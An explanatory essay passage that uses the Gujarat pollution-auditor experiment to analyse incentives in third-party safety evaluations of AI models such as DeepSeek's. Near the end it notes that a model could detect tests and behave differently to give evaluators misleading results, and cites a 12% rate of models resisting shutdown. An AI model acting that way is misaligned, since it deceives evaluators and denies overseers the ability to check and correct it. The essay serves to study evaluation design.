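Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The remaining plants went on choosing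 and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, where a made-up number would look plausible and cause no trouble.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ). The biggest cuts came from the worst polluters, whom the regulator was most likely to punish.

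Concordia's fee from DeepSeek didn't depend on its findings, and DeepSeek couldn't stop publication. Those contract terms fix part of what was wrong with the audits in Gujarat. But DeepSeek still picked its evaluator and can pick another next time. Plants in Gujarat kept their auditors agreeable the same way, and an auditor there with a fixed fee and a promise of no interference could still have worried about losing next year's work.

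A shared fund could remove that worry. If the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul split the $25 million that Astral Codex Ten estimates it would cost to copy the work of METR and Apollo Research, each would pay about $1.6 million. Someone other than the developer would then randomly assign an evaluator to each model. But random assignment needs a fair number of competent evaluators, and China seems to have only a few.

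Repeat measurements would be easier to arrange, at least for developers behind the frontier that release their models' weights. An evaluator that expected CAISI or Fangcun to repeat its tests would have good reason to report the results accurately. But it would have to publish enough of its method for others to repeat the tests, which isn't always safe when they involve biological weapons.

Agreement between two evaluators would be weaker evidence than it was in Gujarat. A chimney can't detect an audit, although a plant manager can, whereas a model that detects both tests could change its behaviour and give both evaluators the same misleading result. No law limits how often a model may resist shutdown either, so a developer can't tell whether it has passed, even if the 12% figure is accurate.

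The largest difference is that Gujarat's plants had no choice about being audited. They cleaned up because honest reports went to a regulator that could close the plants. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia voluntarily, and if strict evaluators made such reports more embarrassing, DeepSeek could stop commissioning them.
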